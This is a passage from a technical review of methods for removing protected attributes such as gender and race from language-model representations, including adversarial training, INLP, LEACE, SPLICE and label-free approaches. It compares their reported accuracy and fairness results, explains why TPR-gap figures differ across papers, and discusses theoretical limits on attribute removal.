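| Equalized losses | 75.3% | 10.8 | 81.8% | 11.1 |
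| Contrastive training | 75.7% | 12.2 | 82.1% | 15.7 |

The last four methods do not use an adversary. Balanced resampling equalizes the number of men and women within each profession before training. FairBatch adjusts the sampling throughout training according to each group's loss. The equalized-loss method changes the loss function so that both groups have similar losses within each label. Contrastive training moves vectors with the same task label closer together and mixes vectors from different groups.

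With better tuning, INLP loses no accuracy on either dataset. It still has a larger TPR gap than the adversaries, by 4 to 5 points on the tweets and 2 points on the biographies. The INLP figures come from a single run and the others are averages over five, so the 2-point difference on the biographies is less certain.

Each row shows one compromise between accuracy and fairness, which fairlib selects by finding the settings whose results are closest to 100% accuracy and a gap of zero. On the tweets, INLP's distance from that point is √(26.7² + 14.4²) = 30.3, compared with 47.7 for the untreated model. A developer willing to accept lower accuracy can get a smaller gap. On the biographies, INLP can reduce the gap to about 5 points if accuracy is allowed to fall to 70%, but at a gap of 4 points, accuracy is about 49%.

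Balanced resampling beats INLP on all four measures, although it removes nothing from the representation. On the biographies, it raises accuracy by 1.6 points while matching the adversaries' TPR gap. Its good result on the tweets is less surprising, because resampling undoes the skew that the experimenters introduced.

This advantage depends on the implementation. In the earlier paper, Han and colleagues balanced the biographies by deleting examples, which left 37,000 of 257,000. The TPR gap fell to 9.7 points, about the same as in fairlib, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points. Weighting the examples instead of deleting them worked worse, with 75.7% accuracy and a gap of 13.9 points. They also report that adding balancing to INLP or to the penalized ensemble improves the results.

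The same paper compares training times. An untreated model took 35 seconds on the tweets and 16 minutes on the biographies. The table gives each method's time as a multiple of these:

| | Tweets | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 14.0 | 6.3 |
| One adversary | 36.1 | 1.3 |
| Three adversaries with penalty | 109.4 | 2.4 |
| Balanced data | 0.8 | 0.7 |

INLP was faster than the adversaries on the tweets but slower on the biographies, where it took about 100 minutes and a single adversary took about 21. So when the encoder is fixed, post-hoc removal is not always faster than adversarial training. Fine-tuning all of BERT against an adversary would change the comparison.

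### Adversaries that also receive the task label

An adversary without the task label pushes the model toward demographic parity, which does not ensure a small TPR gap. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, therefore also give the adversary the task label, as Madras and colleagues had done on patient records.

Their adversary first computes

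s(x) + s_y(x),

where s is a small network shared by all labels and s_y is a separate network for each label y. It then predicts the attribute from this sum. For happy and sad tweets, it can thus learn different rules for recognizing race. Defeating it leads toward equalized odds, as with Zhang and colleagues' adversary.

Han and colleagues selected the fairest version of each method that lost at most 5% of its accuracy on development data. On the tweets, the test results were:

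| | Sentiment accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 72.3% | 38.8 |
| INLP | 70.9% | 14.6 |
| One adversary | 68.1% | 7.1 |
| One adversary with label | 70.3% | 4.8 |
| Three adversaries with penalty | 71.9% | 5.3 |
| Three adversaries with penalty and label | 72.4% | 4.1 |

The label helped in both cases. The difference between the last two rows is small compared with their standard deviations of about 1.5 points over five runs, so it is uncertain whether combining the penalty with the label helps.

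With one ordinary adversary, accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.1 points. Four runs at about 72.6% and a fifth that collapsed to 50% would produce that spread. With a single adversary given the label, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points.

The label-specific networks add parameters, so Han and colleagues also tested a larger adversary without the label. Its gap was 8.0 points, so size alone does not explain the improvement. Training a separate adversary for each label gave a gap of 4.7 points, nearly the same as their design's, but accuracy was 2 points lower and again varied widely.

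The benefit is less clear on the biographies. In fairlib's results, adding the label increased the TPR gap from 9.4 points to 11.0. This may be because 28 professions require 28 label-specific networks. The adversary grows from about 181,000 parameters to 5.1 million, and the networks for rare professions such as rapper have few training examples.

Post-hoc removal can also leave information about an attribute among people with the same label. He and colleagues fitted LEACE to the same RAD-DINO chest X-ray vectors that they then attacked, so its guarantee held for the data as a whole. But a logistic regression that knew a second, binary label still reached AUCs of 56.4% and 53.0% within the two groups defined by that label, where chance is 50%. A variant called TC-LEACE lowered these to 50.2% and 48.3%. INLP addresses the same problem more simply by training its gender classifiers within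 single professions.

### Fair representations and fair decisions

Shen and colleagues found weak correlations between how well a model hides an attribute and how fair its decisions are. This is evidence against many researchers' assumption that hiding an attribute better will make decisions fairer. However, the correlations are less precise than they look, because they were calculated from 100,000 simulated points. Shen and colleagues sorted their models into five groups, fitted a normal distribution to each group's results, and drew 20,000 random points from each distribution.

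The individual results are more convincing. On the tweets, FairBatch reduced the TPR gap from 38.8 points to 9.4, while the attacker's accuracy stayed at 88.4%, slightly above the untreated model's 87.9%. No clear order appears among the methods that try to hide the attribute either. On the biographies, they gave these results:

| | Gender attacker | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 97.6% | 11.4 |
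| Three adversaries with penalty | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| Contrastive training within each profession | 84.9% | 14.8 |
| Contrastive training across all professions | 76.3% | 15.7 |

Contrastive training within each profession barely changed the TPR gap. It should have reduced the gap the most, because it is designed to mix the vectors of men and women in the same profession. Shen and colleagues suspect that it works poorly with many professions, since its results were better when they used only two.

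Leteno and colleagues also found, using a single method, that the TPR gap can shrink while race remains predictable. They trained a network to predict the attribute, froze it, and then trained the main network so that its hidden layer was as independent as possible of the frozen network's. On the tweets, this reduced the TPR gap to 8.6 points at 75.2% accuracy, but an attacker still identified race 86.9% of the time.

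Applying the penalty to the output layers instead of the last hidden layers had the opposite effect, lowering the attacker's accuracy to 64.5% but raising the TPR gap to 29.8 points. Making the original penalty five times stronger lowered the attacker's accuracy to 81.1% and the gap to 6.6 points, but it also lowered sentiment accuracy by 3.1 points. Even stronger penalties reduced sentiment accuracy further without further reducing the attacker's accuracy or the gap.

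Language models can learn stereotyped associations, such as links between a protected group and prestigious job titles. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that the strength of these associations can be independent of the fairness of a model's decisions.

The tables measure both how well each approach hides the protected attribute and how fair the resulting decisions are, so a developer's choice depends on which matters more. On fine-tuned BERT, R-LACE is clearly the best at stopping linear attackers from recovering gender, but it barely changes how equally the model treats male and female surgeons. On the tweets, adversarial training made decisions much fairer but left race easy to recover.

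### Why TPR gaps from different papers don't match

The TPR gap of one model can look very different from paper to paper. For the penalized ensemble on the tweets, it is 8.4 points in *Diverse Adversaries* and 18.5 points in *Balancing out Bias*, although the accuracies agree. The first figure covers only happy tweets. The second is the root mean square of the gaps for happy and sad tweets:

√((8.42² + 24.74²) / 2) = 18.5.

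fairlib uses the second formula too, but its better-tuned version of the ensemble has a gap of 9.6 points. A reader who compared this with the original 8.4 would conclude that tuning had made the model slightly less fair, when it had nearly halved the gap.

A table in *Balancing out Bias*, by Han and colleagues, also seems to contain an error. It lists a gap on the tweets of 31.0 points for the untreated model and 33.8 for INLP, which would mean that INLP widened the gap. Their formula, applied to the gaps in the earlier paper, gives 41.0 for the untreated model but matches the table exactly for INLP and the adversaries.

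The size of the reported gap also depends on the number of groups. In their paper on label-aware adversaries, Han and colleagues divide the biographies into four groups by gender and by the wealth of the person's country. For each profession, they add up the differences between each group's true positive rate (TPR) and the overall rate. This sum equals the ordinary TPR gap when there are two groups, but it is usually larger when there are four. Their untreated model has a gap of 44.5 points on biographies for which other papers report about 15.

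BERT produces one vector per token, and the result depends on whether researchers use the vector of a special first token or the average over all tokens. In Han and colleagues' experiments on balanced training, switching to the average raised profession accuracy by 1.4 points and reduced the TPR gap by 2.4. That is more than the difference between INLP and the adversaries in fairlib's results for the biographies.

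Distances to an ideal point are no safer to compare across papers. Shen and colleagues report a distance of 26.3 for the penalized ensemble on the tweets, while Leteno and colleagues report 1.7 for the same accuracy and TPR gap. Shen and colleagues measure from 100% accuracy and a gap of zero, but Leteno and colleagues measure from the best values that any of the compared methods achieved. Comparisons are safest within one table, against an untreated model that uses the same encoder and formula.

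### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on these two datasets has concentrated on post-hoc removal. *MUtE* (2026) uses BERT vectors for the biographies and DeepMoji vectors for the tweets, and compares its method with LEACE, FaRM, KRaM, LEOPARD and TaCo, all of which edit the vectors of a fixed encoder. Simai and colleagues likewise compare their autoencoder with Obliviator on vectors from frozen language models. On the tweets with sentiment labels, the autoencoder had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than Obliviator, whether they measured fairness by the demographic parity gap or the TPR gap.

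These papers use encoders such as Llama and DeepSeek, which are newer than those in the earlier comparisons, but they do not show how the same models would perform after adversarial fine-tuning. The Llama-3.1-8B experiment on hospital records tested both methods on one model, but there was too little leakage to show how either method would handle vectors like BERT's, which reveal gender in the biographies almost perfectly.

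## When the attribute and the task are correlated

In Han and colleagues' training tweets, dialect alone predicted sentiment 80% of the time. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that such a correlation undermines both adversarial training and post-hoc removal. Both methods rely on a classifier that predicts the attribute, which is the adversary in adversarial training and, in INLP, the linear classifier whose direction is removed. If most surgeons in the data are men and most nurses are women, this classifier can use profession to guess gender. Removing the information it uses then also removes information about profession.

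### Why a gender classifier uses profession

Kumar and colleagues prove that the classifier may use profession even when the gender features alone are enough. They made the setting deliberately easy. The encoder is fixed, its vectors have separate entries for task features and gender features, and a linear classifier could identify everyone's gender from the gender features alone.

Their lemma concerns the max-margin classifier, which picks the boundary farthest from the nearest points. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary on separable data if it trains long enough. The max-margin classifier gives profession some weight if profession also separates the men from the women among the few people closest to the boundary of a classifier that uses only gender features.

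In this invented example, the vector is (profession, gender). The first entry is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and the second is positive for men and negative for women.

| | Vector | Distance from boundary, gender only | Distance from boundary, slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | (0.75, 1) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Male nurses | (−0.75, 2.5) | 2.5 | 1.55 |
| Female surgeons | (0.75, −2.5) | 2.5 | 1.55 |
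| Female nurses | (−0.75, −1) | 1 | 1.25 |

The slanted classifier computes 0.6 × profession + 0.8 × gender. Both classifiers classify everyone correctly, but the slanted one has the wider margin. No boundary can have a wider margin, because the male surgeons and the female nurses are only 2.5 apart. The number of people in each row doesn't affect the margin, so balancing the data would not help here.

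### Equal candidates after one projection

INLP's first round removes the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). Consider a man and a woman with the same weak evidence of being a surgeon, (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1):

Man: w·x = 0.12 + 0.80 = 0.92, so x′ = x − 0.92w = (−0.352, 0.264)

Woman: w·x = 0.12 − 0.80 = −0.68, so x′ = x + 0.68w = (0.608, −0.456)

Before the projection, a fair classifier that predicts "surgeon" whenever the profession feature is positive accepts both the man and the woman. After the projection, it rejects the man and accepts the woman. Retraining the classifier can't fix this, because the projected vectors contain only one quantity, 0.8 × profession − 0.6 × gender, which a second round of projection would also remove.

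Kumar and colleagues' first theorem generalizes the example. INLP's first round normally mixes task features with gender features. If the classifier uses only task features, the round damages those and leaves gender untouched. Later rounds can't undo the damage, and removing each new direction shrinks the vectors further, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

### A wider margin with the adversary at chance

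The second theorem concerns adversarial training of a linear layer on top of a fixed encoder. In the simplest case, this layer outputs a single number, from which both the task classifier and the adversary make their predictions. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of these four kinds of people:

| | Vector | Clean output (profession) | Slanted output (0.8 × profession + 0.6 × gender) |
|---|---|---|---|
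| Male surgeons | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
| Female surgeons | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.8 |
| Male nurses | (−3, 1) | −3 | −1.8 |
| Female nurses | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.4 |

The theorem's adversary has no constant term, so it can use only the sign of the output. Both outputs identify every surgeon, and with either one, an adversary that predicts "man" for positive numbers is correct for the male surgeons and the female nurses, who make up 50% of the people. But the slanted output has a margin of 1.4 instead of 1, so the main task favors it. It gives the man at (0.2, 1) a score of 0.76 and the woman at (0.2, −1) a score of −0.44, so the model accepts him and rejects her.

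Kumar and colleagues prove that such a slanted layer exists whenever gender helps with the task's hardest cases. Under a further assumption, roughly that gender features help the task more than they help the adversary, the slanted layer also has a lower combined loss than the clean layer, so training that starts from the clean layer will move away from it.

In this example, an adversary with an adjustable threshold would reach 75% accuracy on both outputs, so its accuracy still wouldn't show which one is clean. The theorem covers only linear adversaries and max-margin losses, so experiments are needed to tell whether real encoders behave this way.

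### Four datasets with rising correlation

Kumar and colleagues tested both methods on four datasets:

| Dataset | Main task | Attribute to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive? | Author's race |
| Synthetic-Text | Does the text contain a number word? | Length of the text |

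They varied the correlation κ, the share of examples in which the two labels agree, from 0.5 (no correlation) to 0.99. For each of the three real datasets, they drew 10,000 examples and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT.

The INLP test started with a clean classifier, trained only on examples with the same attribute value, such as tweets by women. The attribute can't help such a classifier, so a good removal method should leave its accuracy unchanged. After 20 rounds of INLP, its accuracy on MultiNLI was at chance level for every κ above 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, its accuracy was below 60%. On the synthetic texts, it fell to 50% at every κ, faster when κ was higher.

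Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In the synthetic texts, one can change the length and measure how much the predicted probability moves. At κ = 0.8, the classifier's accuracy first dropped in the seventh round. By then a change in length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had ignored length.

The main classifier stayed frozen in these tests, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrain the last layer after INLP. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues also retrained it after every round. With this retraining, accuracy fell less, but still by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8. On the synthetic texts at κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped in the ninth round, when length changed the prediction by about 10 points.

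Another difference from Ravfogel and colleagues' procedure may matter more. For fair classification, they trained each gender classifier within a single profession, so that it couldn't use profession to predict gender. Kumar and colleagues trained theirs on all the examples, even though their own method for getting a clean attribute classifier uses examples with only one task label. Their results are therefore strong evidence against running INLP without this precaution, but don't show how INLP performs with it.

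### The spuriousness score

To measure how much a classifier f relies on the attribute, Kumar and colleagues look at the minority examples, those that go against the correlation. In MultiNLI, these are contradictions without a negation word and non-contradictions with one. The spuriousness score is

ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f / Acc*|,

where Acc_f is the accuracy of f on the minority examples and Acc* is that of a clean classifier. If the clean classifier is right about 80% of them and f about 60%, the score is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

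Because the score uses an absolute value, it is positive even for a classifier that does better than the clean one. The clean classifier also learns only from examples with one attribute value, so it may be a poor standard for examples with other values. On the synthetic texts, though, the score correlated well with the effect of changing the length (0.83 and 0.95 at two levels of label noise).

Kumar and colleagues tested the adversarial method using gradient reversal with a linear adversary, and chose the adversarial strength that removed the attribute best. On MultiNLI, the score was lower than with ordinary training at every κ, but still far from zero. On the two Twitter datasets, it was not significantly lower. On the synthetic texts, ordinary training scored zero, while adversarial training scored above zero once some of the labels were wrong. When adversarial training started from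 a clean classifier, the score rose on both MultiNLI and the synthetic texts, as the theorem predicts. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced the problem.

The Twitter result doesn't hold for adversarial training in general. On dialect tweets with the equivalent of κ = 0.8, Han and colleagues' single adversary more than halved the TPR gap for happy tweets and raised accuracy. That gap is the difference in accuracy between happy tweets that follow the correlation and those that go against it, so it measures nearly the same thing as the spuriousness score. Han and colleagues kept the pretrained encoder fixed and used a nonlinear adversary, either of which may explain the better result.

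### Recoverable does not mean used

Elazar and Goldberg considered removal a failure if a new attacker could still predict the attribute. Kumar and colleagues objected that a vector can contain an attribute the main classifier doesn't use.

Correlation also lets an attacker succeed even if the vector has no gender features. If κ is 0.9 and the vector contains only the task label, guessing gender from that label is right 90% of the time. On MultiNLI, the adversary's accuracy after training leveled off near κ instead of 50%. An encoder without negation features would give this result, but one that still had some could too.

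The leakage test is still a valid measure of whether the attribute can be recovered from the vectors. If a developer shares the vectors, that recoverability is itself the harm, whether the attacker uses pronouns or profession. But leakage is weak evidence about decisions, as FairBatch's results on the tweets showed.

When the attribute and the task are correlated, the attacker's accuracy also needs a different baseline, the accuracy achievable from the task label alone. Another option is to balance the attacker's data, as Elazar and Goldberg did. All the data in their main experiments were balanced, so the correlation can't explain the leakage they found.

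It is also risky to infer that a model was using an attribute because its accuracy falls when the attribute is removed. Amnesic probing relies on this inference and uses INLP for the removal, but INLP also ruined classifiers that had never used the attribute. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend testing any removal method by applying it to a clean classifier and checking whether the classifier starts to depend on the attribute.

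### A projection that protects the task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, respond with a linear method called SPLICE, the one that He and colleagues analyze under the name SPLINCE. Let c_A be the covariance of the vectors with the attribute and c_Y their covariance with the task label. Linear guardedness requires Pc_A = 0. SPLICE adds the condition Pc_Y = c_Y, and of all the matrices that meet both conditions it uses the one with the smallest average squared edit:

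P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

As in LEACE, W whitens the vectors and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The columns of U span all directions perpendicular to Wc_A. The columns of V span Wc_Y and every direction perpendicular to both Wc_A and Wc_Y. Replacing V with U gives LEACE.

Suppose profession p and gender g are each 1 or −1 with equal probability and agree 80% of the time. Their covariance is then 0.6, so c_A points along (0.6, 1) and c_Y along (1, 0.6). The two methods turn (p, g) into

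LEACE: (p − 0.6g, 0)

SPLICE: (p − 0.6g)/0.64 × (1, 0.6)

Neither gives the same value to candidates with the same p. For the man and the woman with p = 0.2, for example, p − 0.6g is −0.4 and 0.8. Because p covaries with gender, no method that achieves linear guardedness can leave it unchanged. Part of the damage that Kumar and colleagues describe therefore comes from the goal of removing gender, not from a badly trained gender classifier.

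Both outputs contain the same information, p − 0.6g. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularization makes the same predictions after any projection that removes the same directions. SPLICE can therefore help only if the classifier stays frozen or if retraining penalizes large weights. In the example, its output is 1.8 times as long as LEACE's, so the classifier can use smaller weights.

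But this edit is larger than LEACE's, with an average squared distance of 2.1 compared with 1.4. The factor, 1/0.64 here, also grows with the correlation, and would be about 25 if p and g agreed 99% of the time.

Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognize professors in the biographies, varied how strongly being a professor correlated with gender, and tested on data where the two were uncorrelated. They retrained the last layer with a penalty on large weights. SPLICE's accuracy advantage over LEACE and SAL grew with the correlation, both overall and in the worst of the four combinations of label and gender. The pattern was the same in a test on toxic comments, where the attribute was the language. These results are averages over only three and five runs.

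They also edited the last layer's output in frozen Llama models, which had to continue sentences about people in various professions. The goal was to remove stereotypes (plumbers are men) but keep facts (waiters are men, waitresses are women). The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" multiply when a profession's stereotype or factual score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

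| | Stereotype: original, LEACE, SPLICE | Fact: original, LEACE, SPLICE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59, 0.85, 0.79 | 15.71, 12.14, 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84, 0.88, 0.81 | 20.2, 16.32, 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98, 0.88, 0.82 | 19.02, 7.68, 13.43 |

SPLICE always kept more of the factual effect than LEACE, but it exaggerated the effect in the Llama 2 models and weakened it in Llama 3. SPLICE also sometimes fails in a model's middle layers. Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when preserving the covariance improves accuracy.

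### What demographic parity costs any method

Better engineering can't push the cost of demographic parity below the bound that Zhao and Gordon prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Let b₀ and b₁ be the two groups' base rates, the true shares of positive cases, and let e₀ and e₁ be their error rates. Under demographic parity,

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

If parity is only approximate, the right-hand side of the bound shrinks by the demographic parity gap. The bound holds for any encoder and any removal method.

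In Zhang and colleagues' Adult test set, 10.9% of the women and 30.0% of the men have high incomes, so under parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 19.1 points. A classifier could reach this minimum by identifying every high earner and wrongly labeling about 1,035 low-earning women as high earners. According to Zhang and colleagues' counts, the error rates added up to 24.5 points without the adversary and 28.6 with it, even though the adversary left a parity gap of 10 points.

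Zhao and Gordon trained a network on Adult with an adversary on its last hidden layer. In their version of the data, the base rates differ by 19.7 points. All figures are in percentage points:

| Weight of adversary | Overall error | Sum of error rates | Difference in error rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 27.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
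| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

Most of the parity gap disappeared while the sum of error rates rose by two points. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added another 6.5 points to that sum and barely reduced the gap further. Here, a badly chosen weight added more error than the bound required.

Zhao and Gordon also prove that similar representations bring the two groups' error rates closer together if the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. In their test, the difference in error rates hardly changed.

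The bound doesn't apply to equalized odds, which a perfect classifier satisfies. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* points out that it doesn't apply to accuracy parity either, where both groups have the same error rate. The bound also doesn't always apply under linear guardedness, because two groups with the same average score can still get positive decisions at different rates. In the SPLICE example, p − 0.6g is positive for every surgeon and negative for every nurse, so a classifier with a threshold of 0 makes no mistakes, although the base rates are 80% for men and 20% for women.

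### How much information can survive

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much of the original vector X can survive in an edited vector Z that is fully independent of the attribute A. The answer doesn't depend on any task. The mutual information between Z and X satisfies

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A),

where H(X | A) is the uncertainty about the vector that remains once one knows the person's group. To see why, note that Z is computed from X alone, so knowing A as well as X reveals nothing more about Z. This gives I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A). The first term is zero, and the second can't exceed H(X | A). Anyone who wants to keep more than H(X | A) bits must leak at least the excess.

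Some data make it possible to reach this limit. The shares of the different vectors must be the same in both groups, apart from their order. Here is an invented case with only one vector for each combination of gender and profession:

| | Share of own gender | Code after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 70% | 1 |
| Male nurses | 30% | 2 |
| Female surgeons | 30% | 2 |
| Female nurses | 70% | 1 |

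In each group, 70% of the people get code 1, so the code is independent of gender. It keeps 0.88 bits of information about the original vector, the maximum. But with equal numbers of men and women, half the people with each code are surgeons, so the code is useless for predicting profession.

Another edit outputs the profession but randomly relabels 20 of every 100 men from surgeon to nurse and 20 of every 100 women from nurse to surgeon. Its output is also independent of gender, and it gives the right profession 80% of the time, the highest accuracy possible under Zhao and Gordon's bound. But it keeps only 0.40 bits of information about the original vector. So when the attribute and the task are correlated, keeping the most information overall can be the wrong goal for a developer with a particular task in mind.

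If the shares don't match, no edit reaches the limit. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* then assigns the codes partly at random, to keep as much information as possible. Finding the best assignment is computationally hard, but a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits of the best for each pair of distributions it matches.

On synthetic data with matching shares, the method reached the limit. INLP and LEACE kept more information but leaked the attribute, while FaRM and KRaM removed the attribute along with most of the other information. When used to remove gender from GloVe embeddings and religion from OpenAI's embeddings of online comments, the method leaked less of the attribute than the others, and a neural network could reconstruct the original vectors from its output about as well as from FaRM's or KRaM's.

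The guarantee assumes that there are finitely many vectors, that their probabilities are known, and that no vector occurs in more than one group. In real data almost every text has its own vector, so the researchers had to estimate the probabilities from samples. The proof of perfect removal therefore does not apply exactly.

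## When attribute labels are missing or the encoder is too large to retrain

Adversarial training, INLP, LEACE and Obliviator all require examples labeled with the protected attribute. *Balancing out Bias* (Han et al.) acknowledges that such labels are normally unavailable. Few users disclose their race or age, and privacy law limits what a company may record. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice.

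Both methods use attribute labels only for fitting, so a debiased model can make predictions without knowing anyone's attribute, as Han and colleagues point out for their label-aware adversary. Labels for some of the training examples may therefore be enough.

### An adversary trained on a labeled subset

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, let the main task and the adversary use different examples. With θ for the encoder and the main-task classifier, and φ for the adversary, the training problem is

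min over θ of max over φ of Σᵢ loss(Yᵢ, Pred(xᵢ)) − λ Σⱼ loss(Aⱼ, Adv(xⱼ)).

The first sum runs over examples with a task label, and the second over examples with an attribute label. The two sets can overlap but don't have to.

They tested this on the skewed dialect tweets and fixed DeepMoji encoder from their work on diverse adversaries, hiding the race labels of a random share of the 100,000 training tweets. With labels for 10% of the tweets, the trade-off between accuracy and the TPR gap was about as good as with all the labels. With 1%, or 1,000 tweets, the method still reduced the gap, but accuracy was lower for any given gap. This fits Beutel and colleagues' finding on Adult, where gender labels for 500 people had a clear effect.

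On a hate speech dataset of about 31,000 training tweets, using labels for the author's age on only 0.1% of the tweets, or about 31, gave results close to using all the labels. An adversary can hardly learn to recognize age from so few examples, so something other than removing age may have reduced the gap. The paper has no control with random age labels.

The method also needs more labels than these percentages suggest, because Han and colleagues hid labels only in the training data and tuned λ using the TPR gap on development data. For the dialect tweets, the development set had 8,000 labeled examples, eight times as many as the smallest training subset.

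A developer with no attribute labels for the main dataset can try using labels from another dataset. Han and colleagues trained the adversary on race labels from the hate speech tweets while the main task used the dialect tweets. The results were worse than with 1% of the dialect tweets' own labels, but some models roughly halved the TPR gap with little loss of accuracy. A similar experiment on part-of-speech tagging used the ages of people who wrote online reviews. At best, it reduced the accuracy gap between age groups from 1.74 to 1.57 points, too small a change to mean much on 600 test sentences.

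Post-hoc removal needs no changes when only some of the data is labeled. A developer can fit a projection to the labeled vectors and apply it to all the others. But a small sample makes the fit less precise, so with 1,000 labels and BERT's 768-number vectors, a linear classifier may still be able to predict the attribute for new people.

### Hiding shortcuts instead of an attribute

Yin, Wang and Ling (2025), in *MABR*, train an encoder adversarially without any attribute labels. They look for examples that the main model probably classifies by a shortcut, such as associating "nurse" with female pronouns:

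1. Train the main model for one pass through the data. At every layer of the encoder, also train a detector, a classifier that predicts from the layer's output whether the main model will classify the example correctly. The detector does not receive the task label.
2. Flag the examples that a detector scores above a threshold. If a detector can tell that the model will be right without knowing the task, the example probably contains an easy clue. Also flag every example that the main model gets wrong.
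3. At every layer, train an adversary to distinguish flagged examples from the rest, and use gradient reversal to make the encoder hide the difference. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each batch while the detectors continue to train.

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the dialect tweets and the biographies, averaging over five runs:

| | Sentiment accuracy | TPR gap, tweets | Profession accuracy | TPR gap, biographies |
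|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 77.1% | 24.3 | 86.9% | 13.5 |
| INLP | 75.3% | 19.8 | 85.7% | 13.1 |
| R-LACE | 73.9% | 14.0 | 86.8% | 13.3 |
| JTT | 76.2% | 19.1 | 84.9% | 13.2 |
| BLIND | 75.9% | 20.2 | 82.6% | 13.6 |
| MABR | 76.6% | 13.7 | 85.7% | 10.1 |

JTT and BLIND don't need attribute labels either. JTT trains a second model with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong, and BLIND gives less weight to examples that are easy for an auxiliary model. MABR had the smallest gap on both datasets. With RoBERTa as the encoder, it cut the gap from 26.1 points to 12.6 on the tweets and from 13.2 to 10.9 on the biographies.

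INLP and R-LACE are the only methods in the comparison that use attribute labels, so the comparison doesn't show how MABR compares with an adversary trained on real labels. Yin and colleagues also didn't train any attackers. MABR's adversaries aren't trained to predict race or gender, so there is little reason to expect MABR to hide either one.

It is also unclear how well the detectors find shortcuts. On the tweets, they were more than 79% accurate before adversarial training, which Yin and colleagues consider high. But a detector that always answered "correct" would be about 77% accurate, because the main model is right that often. The detectors still seem to help somewhat. When Yin and colleagues replaced them with JTT's way of choosing examples and kept the adversarial training, the gap on the tweets rose from 13.7 to 17.3 points.

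### Self-descriptions in place of labels

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, use what people write about themselves as a substitute for labels. Their method, H-SAL, is a version of SAL, the orthogonal projection that removes the directions in which the vectors covary most with the attribute. SAL computes these covariances from attribute labels. H-SAL runs each person's self-description through a text encoder to get a second vector h, and computes

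Ω = mean of xhᵀ,

a matrix with the covariance between every entry of x and every entry of h (if both are centered). A singular value decomposition of Ω lists the directions in x by how strongly they covary with the self-description. H-SAL removes the top k. One projection can therefore reduce information about several attributes at once.

Shao and colleagues prove a bound on how much the top direction must correlate with the attribute. In the most favorable case, with correlations a between x and h and b between h and the attribute, the bound is

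ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

or zero if that is negative. If a and b are both 0.9, the correlation is at least 0.62. If both are 0.7, the bound is zero. It also describes only what the projection removes, not what remains in the other directions. Any information about the attribute that is absent from the self-description can stay in x.

The data come from four question-and-answer communities on Stack Exchange. The main task is to predict whether readers rated an answer highly, given the answer and the question's title. The self-description is the "About me" text on the answerer's profile, and about 90% of the candidate users had a usable one. Shao and colleagues measured the gap for five attributes, including the user's reputation and level of activity on the site. They inferred gender from first names and grouped display names into five clusters of similar names. No user appears in both the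 training and test data.

They never fine-tuned the three encoders, BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The table shows average TPR gaps in percentage points for two of the communities:

| Attribute | StackOverflow: no removal, SAL, H-SAL | English: no removal, SAL, H-SAL |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | 4.9, 2.0, 1.3 | 9.9, 9.1, 6.2 |
| Gender | 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 | 9.9, 9.8, 9.5 |
| Country | 11.5, 3.4, 2.0 | 10.1, 9.8, 9.4 |
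| Reputation | 8.6, 0.2, 0.3 | 9.8, 4.9, 4.9 |
| Engagement | 7.7, 0.5, 0.5 | 9.6, 3.6, 6.5 |

Across all four communities, H-SAL had a smaller gap than SAL in 13 of 20 comparisons, tied in two and had a larger gap in five. Its accuracy was lower in all 20, by 0.2 to 3.8 points.

But H-SAL removed 50 directions, while SAL removed only about as many as there were groups. When SAL also removed 50, its gap for display names on StackOverflow fell to 1.6 points, so part of H-SAL's advantage comes from removing more directions. Shao and colleagues suggest choosing the number of directions without attribute labels, by looking for a sharp drop in the singular values or setting a limit on lost accuracy. But they used 50 because it reduced the gaps most, which can't be determined without attribute labels.

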